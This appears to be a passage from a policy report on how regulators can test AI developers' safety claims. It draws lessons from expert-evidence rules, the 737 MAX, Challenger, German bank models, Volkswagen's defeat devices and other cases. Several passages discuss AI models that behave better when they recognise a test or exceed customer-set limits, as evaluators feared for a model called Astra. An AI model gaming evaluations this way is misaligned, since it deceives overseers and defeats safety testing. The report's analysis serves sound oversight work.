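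Estimating the value of coins in a jar is very different from making AI policy, and a company with a reputation to protect may behave differently from a volunteer in a laboratory. Even so, officials shouldn't assume that a conflict of interest has been dealt with because a developer has declared it. In the later experiments, people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it beside unbiased advice. A regulator could therefore put an outside estimate next to the developer's, so that officials don't have to guess how much to discount the developer's figure.

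### How courts screen experts

Judges have faced this problem for longer than AI regulators have. In the 19th century, American courts let almost any qualified expert testify and relied on cross-examination to expose bad ones. By the end of the century, lawyers and newspapers were complaining that experts contradicted each other for pay. Courts have since tried two ways of screening experts before a jury hears them.

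The first way was to ask the experts' own profession. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to rely on an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court refused because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge applying this standard needs to know little science but must decide whose opinions to count. As *Expertise on Trial* notes, a narrow definition of the field tends to favour whoever is offering the evidence. If the field for a new interpretability tool consists of the people who build such tools, they will probably accept it, though machine-learning researchers as a whole might not.

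The second way requires judges to assess the method themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, and whether its field accepts it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". When the case returned to the appeals court, the judge who wrote its opinion called himself and his colleagues "largely untrained in science" (quoted in Hans and Saks, 2018, *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*).

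Two later rulings closed gaps that an expert could have exploited. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge need not accept a conclusion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court applied the same scrutiny to technical experts, including an analyst who blamed a burst tyre on a defect. It expected experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary professional work.

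A regulator can apply that last standard by asking a developer whether it would give a new model access to its own production systems based on a particular test. If it would not, the developer should explain why the regulator should accept the same test on behalf of the developer's customers.

Many judges nevertheless kept admitting weak testimony and leaving juries to decide how much weight to give it. In December 2023, the federal courts amended Rule 702, which governs expert evidence, to stop this. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

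### Rule 707 and machines that nobody can explain

Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on an AI system to defend it, but may not require the same of a police officer who merely ran a facial-recognition program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts such rules for the federal courts, proposed closing this gap with a Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's standards to the machine's output.

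The proposal has stalled. Public comment closed in February 2026, and most commenters found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. On 7 May the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but decided to hear from technologists in the autumn before going further. The body above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence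 Law's AI Problem* (2026).

The redraft has no legal force, but its explanatory note addresses opacity more directly than the older rules do. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges that they should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. The side offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether the studies were done under conditions similar to those of the case and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. A developer that cannot explain its model could in principle still meet this standard, but it would need measurements to do so.

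### The Daubert factors applied to one assurance

An AI regulator reading a company's letter can ask the same questions, though none of these rules binds it. For example, a hypothetical company might write, "Our model stays within the limits that customers set. In 300 test runs it never exceeded them."

| Factor | How the assurance fares | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Others could repeat the 300 runs, but "stays within the limits" has no stated conditions, so the company could explain away almost any failure | List the tasks, tools and limits covered, and say what would count as a failure |
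| Review by other experts | The company has published a summary that no outsider reviewed | Give an outside evaluator the test design and all the transcripts |
| Error rate | The company reports no failures, but not how often an unsafe model would pass the test | Run the test on models trained to break limits and report how many pass |
| General acceptance | Researchers accept such tests as evidence of usual behaviour, but not as proof that a model has no rare or hidden faults | Claim only what the test can support |

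If a model exceeds its limits with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result, roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 clean runs, that rate is about 1%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To lower that rate to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

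Even that calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Joiner's experts faced a similar objection because they used studies of infant mice to draw conclusions about an adult electrician. The official can reject the first sentence of the assurance and still accept the second, which reports what happened in 300 runs.

### How well do judges manage?

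In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 American state trial judges. Most supported the role that *Daubert* gave them and found its criteria useful. The researchers then asked the judges to explain how they would apply each criterion. Only about 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and about 4% clearly understood error rates. Far more understood peer review and general acceptance.

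The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who explains a concept badly over the telephone might still use it sensibly with a case file in front of them. But officials without scientific training probably have the same weakness. If they rely on the criteria they find easiest, they will favour claims that come with publications and well-known supporters, which large developers can easily supply. A standard form would help, because an official can understand "12 of 40 unsafe models passed this test" without knowing philosophy of science.

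Brewer's own solution was to give legal authority to people who also have scientific training. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also thought that people can reliably judge a scientific claim only if they have expertise in its field, but they distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory experts can do the field's work, while interactional experts can't do it but have spent so long among those who do that they can discuss it as a specialist would.

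Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, tested the idea on himself. He and one of the physicists each answered a set of questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to tell from the answers which was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

A regulator could hire such people for AI more easily than it could hire leading model builders. They would know which questions a developer would rather avoid, and would notice when it used a term loosely. But they could not rerun an experiment to check its results, and their understanding of the models would quickly go out of date. They would also have to learn from practitioners, many of whom work for the companies being examined. An official should therefore ask such an adviser which laboratories taught them the subject, and consult a second adviser who learned it elsewhere.

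### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence available to a layperson, because a statement that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack, and a layperson can see this without learning astronomy. Track records also offer officials a solution to Brewer's difficulty with credentials, since experts who have proved themselves can vouch for others.

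A developer has to build a track record by making statements that somebody can later mark right or wrong. Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability would be such a statement if it came with figures, such as finding at least 80% of planted faults with no more than one false alarm in 20 clean models. A company should also register all its predictions in advance. Otherwise, it could publicise only its successes.

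The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to turn such records into weights. An analyst asks experts questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, 50% below the middle and 95% below the high.

Suppose a regulator has 20 unpublished test results and asks two engineers for a low, middle and high estimate of each. If an engineer's estimates were perfectly calibrated, about one of the 20 results would fall below the low estimate, nine between the low and middle estimates, nine between the middle and high estimates, and one above the high estimate.

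| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Engineer A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 95% |
| Engineer B | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.026 | 1.6 | 5% |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in each interval and *p* is the share expected there. The result is 0.89 for A and 9.3 for B, which correspond to probabilities of 0.83 and 0.026 in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The information scores, which are invented for this example, are higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Multiplying the two scores gives each engineer's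 weight.

Engineer B sounds more precise but was overconfident, since seven of the 20 true answers fell outside B's ranges when only two should have. When the regulator asks both engineers how often a new model will exceed its limits, it therefore gives B's forecast 5% of the weight and the other engineer's 95%. Many analysts would exclude B for scoring below a cut-off such as 0.05. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the method and found that most of the experts scored below 0.05, so the regulator should not expect distinguished engineers to do well.

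Regulators could use this method on developers' staff now, at least for things that evaluators routinely measure. For example, before the UK AI Security Institute published its results for Astra, it could have asked OpenAI's engineers to predict them. On later questions, it would then have given less weight to any engineer who had confidently forecast no malicious actions. The institute would have had to keep the results secret until it had the forecasts. It would also have had to choose the engineers itself, because a company would otherwise send its best forecasters and let someone else write the safety claims.

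The method is much less useful for the rare disasters that worry legislators most. No regulator has 20 past catastrophes to test engineers on, and an engineer who is good at predicting common failures may be poor at predicting unprecedented ones. The scores also measure skill, not honesty, so an engineer could forecast all 20 sealed results truthfully, earn a heavy weight, and then slant the answer to the one question that decides whether the company may release its model. A regulator can make this riskier for the engineer by asking only for forecasts it can check within a few months of release, and by counting the results in the engineer's next score.

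## What happened when past regulators relied on makers' assurances?

AI developers have not made safety claims for long enough to have much of a track record. Aircraft makers, car makers and banks have made such claims for decades, and inquiries, courts and economists have sometimes established later what the companies knew at the time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, flight-control software that relied on that one sensor, then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

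The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has let manufacturers' employees do part of that work for more than 50 years. At Boeing, these employees stayed on the company's payroll but had a duty to represent the FAA. The agency delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA had originally kept approval of a safety analysis that covered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, but handed it to Boeing in December 2016, three months before certifying the aircraft. In January 2017 it rejected a second analysis because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version.

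Boeing told the FAA that MCAS was an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. In minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees wrote that if the company emphasised MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They therefore decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as part of Speed Trim. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

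The description was technically accurate. Boeing has also pointed out that it told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and sometimes called it new. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The panel believed the agency's technical staff would probably have demanded a closer study if they had fully understood MCAS.

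Boeing also assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. That figure matched FAA guidance, for which the panel could find no supporting studies. In a simulator in 2012, one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Another took about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Boeing recorded the slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees representing the FAA knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the agency, and no rule required them to.

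A simulator training requirement for pilots could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required the training, and Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more.

Some of the people who vouched for MCAS knew little about it. In March 2016 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. He later told investigators he had not known that it depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted slowly to it. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

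People closer to the work could also be wrong. When a Boeing employee asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, an engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS did not shut down immediately in either crash.

Boeing's assurance about another feature was false. In August 2017 the company learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed was not working on most MAX aircraft. A year later it gave Lion Air, the airline that suffered the first crash, a manual that explained how the alert worked but did not mention the fault.

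After the Indonesian crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later. The committee began its investigation only after that second crash, and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgments of motive, but the minutes and test records came from Boeing itself.

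### Challenger and the choice of insider

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed widely about the risk of losing a space shuttle. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

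NASA was a public agency, not a company facing a regulator, but it also depended on others' confidence. Congress funded the programme, and astronauts and a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, trusted it with their lives. Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated to protect their funding, or might have believed their own figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers (quoted on the blog Laboratorium, 2003).

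Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, too few flights to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. An official who began by giving each side an even chance should then have put only a 56% chance on the managers being right. The loss on the 25th flight made the full record nearly 800 times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

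Anyone could have learned the engineers' view before the accident by asking them, though how they asked mattered. Feynman recalled in a memoir that he gave three engineers and their manager slips of paper and told each to write down the chance of an engine failure. The engineers all put it at roughly 1 in a few hundred. The manager avoided giving a number at first, then settled on 1 in 100,000. If Feynman had asked aloud, the engineers might have waited for their manager to answer.

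An AI regulator that receives a reassuring probability from a chief executive can also ask the people who ran the tests for their own estimates. It should ask each of them about the part they worked on, because insiders with technical training can also be wrong, as was the Boeing engineer who thought MCAS would shut itself down. If the staff's answers differed greatly from the executive's, the regulator would know that the company's figure did not represent everyone who understood the evidence, though the staff could still be wrong.

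### German banks' own risk models

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Under older rules, the amount depended on broad categories of loan. An international agreement called Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks calculate the amount with their own models once supervisors had approved them. Regulators reasoned, sensibly, that a bank knows its borrowers better than any official does. But a bank could hold less capital if it reported a lower chance of default.

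A bank could cut its required capital for a typical loan to a large company by about a fifth if it reported a 1% chance that the borrower would default within a year when the true chance was 2%. For a loan of €100 million, the Basel II formula required about €7.4 million of capital at 1% and about €9.2 million at 2%. These figures assume that the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default and that the loan had two and a half years to run.

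Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual German loans to test whether banks did this. They took advantage of the banks' staged introduction of the new models, which put some loans under the new rules while others remained under the old ones. For each loan under the new rules, they could compare the bank's reported probability of default with whether the borrower defaulted. In a working-paper version, they found that banks' estimates were systematically too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

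The new rules arrived just before the financial crisis, and a recession could produce the same gap without any distortion by banks, because more borrowers default than anyone expects. The researchers therefore compared loans to the same company in the same year. A company's probability of going bankrupt in a given year is the same whichever rules apply to its loans, yet banks reported lower probabilities for loans under the new rules, according to a Cato Institute summary. An earlier paper on the German data, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such prediction error for loans under the traditional approach, where a low estimate did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold.

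Other findings make an innocent mistake less likely. Behn and colleagues found that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it. Banks also charged higher interest on loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that the staff who set the rates assessed risk more realistically than the models. None of this shows that anyone lied. A bank choosing between two defensible models might have preferred the one that required less capital, and made the same kind of choice many times.

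Unlike the FAA, the authorities already had what they needed to discover the problem, because the data came from a credit register that Germany's central bank ran. If a bank forecasts that 1% of 10,000 loans will default in a year, it should expect about 100 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would rarely fall outside 80 to 120, so 200 defaults would give an official good reason to question the model after a single year. But real defaults cluster in bad years, so a fair check would also compare the bank with others that had lent to the same companies.

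### Volkswagen's recognition of the official test

Volkswagen told American regulators that its diesel cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and regulators had genuine results from an official laboratory test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016), the company had installed software that switched on the full pollution controls when it detected that a car was being tested, then turned them off in normal driving. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, so the software could look for signs such as a steering wheel that never turned.

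Volkswagen's deception lasted for years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* covers cars from model years 2009 to 2016. The deception began to emerge when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The researchers, who were not looking for cheating, fitted portable equipment to three cars in California and found excess emissions from two of them, both Volkswagens. An account on the website of the Swiss university EPFL says that Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times more in real driving than in the laboratory, and that the Council gave regulators the results in May 2014.

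Volkswagen had known about the results since March, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication. It denied cheating until September 2015 and confessed only after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation. Employees were still deleting files at that point. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and paid $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

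Regulators would face a similar problem with an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test, as evaluators feared Astra might. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A developer may therefore report misleading results in good faith, and investigators who search its emails may find no evidence of deception.

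The remedy would only partly work for AI models. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so a few days of road tests were enough to expose Volkswagen. A regulator could similarly measure how often a model exceeds its instructions in a sample of real work, with protections for customers' privacy. But it could not wait for real use to reveal whether a model would help someone make a weapon. For such dangers it has to rely on artificial tests, and a capable model may detect signs of a test that the evaluators did not know they had left.

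### What would have exposed the problems sooner

| Case | Evidence that officials lacked or did not use | What would have brought it out | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | A test pilot's slow reaction in 2012 | A duty to hand over every adverse test result | A complete list of tests run before release, including failures |
| Challenger | The working engineers' estimates | Asking them separately from their managers | Private estimates from the staff who ran the tests |
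| German banks | Default records in the credit register | Comparing each bank's forecasts with defaults every year | Comparing predicted misbehaviour with the rate after release |
| Volkswagen | Emissions on ordinary roads | Unannounced measurement outside the laboratory | Sampling how models behave in real use |

Only the Volkswagen case required a new measurement; in the other three, somebody already had the evidence. Officials could have obtained it easily, but they had to know what to ask for. The FAA could hardly have asked for the 2012 simulator result specifically, so a general duty to disclose adverse results would have helped it more than a power to demand particular documents.

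The cases also differ in how quickly ordinary experience exposes a false assurance. Loans default every month, so regulators can soon check a bank's forecasts against actual defaults. Shuttle losses were so rare that NASA could learn almost nothing about the risk from 24 successful flights. Developers' claims about everyday errors resemble the banks' forecasts, and officials can check them by counting the errors. Claims about catastrophic misuse are closer to the shuttle managers' estimate, so a clean record since release is only weak evidence for them.

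### When self-reporting worked

The best-known example of people reliably reporting their own mistakes also comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

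The FAA set up a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received roughly two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards, and sends out warnings. If someone files a report within 10 days of unintentionally breaking a rule, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents.

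These rules give pilots a reason to report, because reporting usually spares them the penalty they would risk if they stayed silent and the FAA found out. Pilots also share the danger, since they fly through the same airspace, and they generally know when they have had a near miss. The system still cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people see one and don't report it.

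NASA's arrangement and the FAA's use of Boeing employees as its representatives both relied on insiders to volunteer bad news, but only NASA's made it safe to do so. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had no duty to report the slow reaction in the simulator, and they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

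A missing report can do as much harm as a false one. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew on the same aircraft faced the same malfunction. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use the switches that cut power to the motor MCAS was using. They landed safely, but the captain recorded only several warnings in the maintenance log and did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not have that information.

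AI companies could exchange reports of near misses in a similar way. Anthropic found its 2026 test incidents only after OpenAI's public disclosure led it to search its records, and a confidential system might have prompted that search sooner. But unlike a pilot, a developer may not notice an incident, and it can lose sales or face new restrictions by reporting a pattern of failures, even if the regulator waives any fine. NASA's reporting system therefore suits individual mistakes and surprising incidents better than a company's overall claim that its product is safe.

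### Are these cases typical?

Governments rarely hold inquiries into makers' assurances that turned out to be true. Anyone who judges makers' honesty by disasters, or by notorious cases such as the tobacco industry's funding of research, will therefore overestimate how often makers mislead.

Suppose regulators accept 1,000 assurances, of which 100 are false, and 10 of the false ones lead to a disaster and an inquiry. A historian who studied only the inquiries would find that all 10 assurances were false. The inquiries could be the same whether 10 or 500 of the 1,000 assurances were false. They would also leave out the false assurances that did no visible harm. Regulators who study only disasters can therefore become too suspicious of makers in general and still miss many of the makers who misled them.

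The FAA had a reasonable defense of delegating certification work to manufacturers. From 2010 to 2018, manufacturers' employees often did more than 90% of that work, while American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in that whole period. This record shows that delegation did not make flying in America dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of honest assurances than it seems. It also reflects good pilots, careful maintenance and older, proven designs. It covers only American carriers, so neither 737 MAX crash would appear in it. And nobody knows what the record would have been if the FAA had done more of the work itself.

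The committee investigated delegation at Boeing but not at any other manufacturer. Officials cannot tell whether 39% of employees feeling undue pressure is a warning sign or normal for the industry without comparable surveys from companies whose aircraft had no such trouble.

To get a fair sample, researchers would list every safety claim that regulators had accepted from a group of makers over some period, rather than start from known disasters. They would then draw claims at random and investigate each as thoroughly as an air crash. They would need to decide in advance what counted as false, and to treat a misleading description like Boeing's separately from a lie like Volkswagen's. They would also need similar claims that regulators had verified themselves, to learn whether relying on the maker made errors more common. If 5% of the claims were false, checking 60 would give a 95% chance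 of finding at least one false claim. Checking 400 would usually put the estimated rate between 3% and 7%.

Of the four cases, the German study comes closest to this standard, because it started with loans rather than failed banks and had a comparison group. Its results are less dramatic than the others. It found estimates that consistently favoured the banks, and did so more strongly where the banks had more to gain, but no single spectacular deception. This pattern is probably a better guide to what a regulator should expect from an ordinary assurance, though the rarer frauds and concealments may cause most of the harm.

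An AI regulator could begin collecting a fair sample of developers' claims with the next system card a developer publishes. The regulator would number the card's factual claims on the day of release, pick some at random, and pay someone to check them whether or not anything had gone wrong.

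## What happened when companies said a thing could not be done or explained?

Companies have also asked regulators for lighter duties by saying they could not meet stricter ones. AI developers make the same argument when they use a disclaimer to avoid liability or a duty to give reasons. Carmakers, lenders and a maker of criminal-risk scores argued this earlier, and in some of those cases it is now fairly clear how much of what they said was true.

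### Detroit and the 1975 emission limits

In December 1970 Congress ordered a cut of at least 90% in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon (unburned fuel) emissions from new cars, starting with 1975 models. Congress knew that existing technology could not achieve this, and it set the deadline to force the industry to develop better technology. It also had reason to doubt that the industry would move quickly on its own, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, a case the companies settled.

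Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone the limits for a year if an applicant showed that the technology was not available. The agency also had to find that manufacturers had made good-faith efforts, that a delay was essential to the public interest, and that a National Academy of Sciences study had not shown the technology to be available. Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all, and four went to court.

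The evidence, as the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) describes it, came from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and nobody had driven any of them 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. Ruckelshaus thought these results said little about what the companies could achieve by 1975, so he relied on a calculation:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

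The EPA used a deterioration factor of about 0.8 for Ford's cars, which meant that they would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. The hydrocarbon limit was 0.41 grams per mile, so a car could emit 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles and pass under the EPA's factor, but no more than 0.16 under the Academy's. The EPA never explained why Ford's cars would not deteriorate. General Motors had done little testing of the most effective kind of catalyst, so the agency estimated how a converter tested mainly on Fords would affect the untreated exhaust of a GM engine. The prediction for the three big companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

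| Question | Who had to show it | What they offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the technology unavailable? | The companies, which held the data on their own cars | Tests of real cars | Enough, on the balance of probabilities |
| Was the EPA's contrary prediction reliable? | The EPA, which had devised the method | Calculations with several unexplained assumptions | Not enough |
| Had the companies tried in good faith, and would a delay serve the public? | The EPA had to make findings | No findings yet | Sent back to the EPA, with 60 days to decide |

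Judge Harold Leventhal, who wrote the opinion, also compared the harm from wrongly granting a delay with the harm from wrongly refusing one. The Academy expected a year's delay to add little pollution, because 1974 cars would already be much cleaner than older ones. A wrong refusal could put a large part of the economy at risk. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrong refusal by relaxing the limits later. Leventhal replied that a late relaxation would punish the company that had tried hardest. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would be left with cars that performed worse than those of rivals that had failed to meet the limits.

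Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the EPA, but admitted he didn't know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to say whether the agency's statistics were sound. He wanted the EPA to let hostile experts challenge its methods before it decided, so that judges would not have to check the engineering themselves.

The tests could not fully prove inability, because they showed only what the companies' cars had done so far, which depended on what the companies had chosen to try. GM had focused mainly on a different type of catalyst. The good-faith condition was meant to catch companies that failed because they hadn't tried, but Ruckelshaus had not ruled on it. An AI developer that has spent little on interpretability can truthfully say that it cannot explain its model, so officials should ask what the developer has attempted and how many people worked on it.

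### What Honda and the catalytic converter achieved

Honda, which was not among the applicants, built an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. In this engine, the CVCC, a spark lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, and the flame spread into a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The fuel burned more completely, so less of it reached the exhaust. The EPA tested Honda's prototypes in late 1972, after it had refused the applications and before the court ruled, and they passed. Honda put the engine in its 1975 Civic. It also converted a full-size Chevrolet Impala, which met the limits in EPA tests too.

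Ruckelshaus granted the postponement in April 1973 but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. The national limits allowed roughly four times the emissions that Congress's limits would have, but they were still tight enough that manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models. Converters use metals such as platinum to help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Ernest Starkman, a GM vice-president, had warned that forcing converters onto 1975 cars could conceivably stop the company's entire production. GM fitted them across its 1975 range, and production continued.

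Congress and the EPA put off the full limits several more times, and the second of the two took effect with 1981 models, so nobody can say whether Detroit could have met them in 1975. Honda showed that a car could meet the limits, but a few prototypes and a small family car do not show that three companies could have re-engineered millions of large cars in two years. The companies' plea was probably half true. Starkman's warning was more alarming and much further from the truth.

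### Are predicted costs usually too high?

One famous dispute isn't enough to tell whether such pleas are usually exaggerated. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules, too low for 6, and neither for the other 7. This suggests a tendency to overestimate but doesn't establish one, because if forecasts were equally likely to miss in either direction, at least 12 of the 18 misses would still be too high about 12% of the time.

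Most of these forecasts came from regulators, so they are only indirect evidence about companies' claims. But agencies get many of their figures from the firms that will have to pay, and those firms have a reason to report high numbers.

A forecast of total cost can also be too high because the rule achieved less than planned. Harrington and colleagues found that this was often the explanation. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $1,000 a ton, but it removes only 60. The total cost is $60,000 instead of $100,000, but the estimate of $1,000 a ton was right and the air is dirtier than planned. For EPA and workplace-safety rules, estimates of cost per unit were too high about as often as too low. They were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, which leave companies free to look for cheaper methods. Much of the error came from inventions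 nobody had foreseen when the agency issued the rule.

The sample also leaves out cases where a company persuaded an agency to abandon a rule, because nobody found out what compliance would have cost. These missing cases include both the most successful exaggerations and the correct warnings that a rule was impossible to meet. An official would be wrong to cut every company's estimate by a standard fraction. It would be more useful to ask which figures in the estimate depend on nobody finding a cheaper method.

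### Asilomar

In the 1970s, some biologists admitted that they could not judge the danger of their own work and asked for limits on it. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly called for a pause in certain experiments.

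About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments and to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in 1976, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

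The warning delayed the signers' own experiments in a competitive field, which is good evidence that they meant it. The danger nevertheless seems to have been much smaller than they feared. In experiments published in 1979, bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at about that time. Decades of work under looser precautions have produced no known epidemic, whereas a clean record under strict ones would have proved little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it.

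Critics have also asked whether the scientists were trying to keep outsiders from regulating them. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which narrowed the discussion to questions for laboratory specialists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed.

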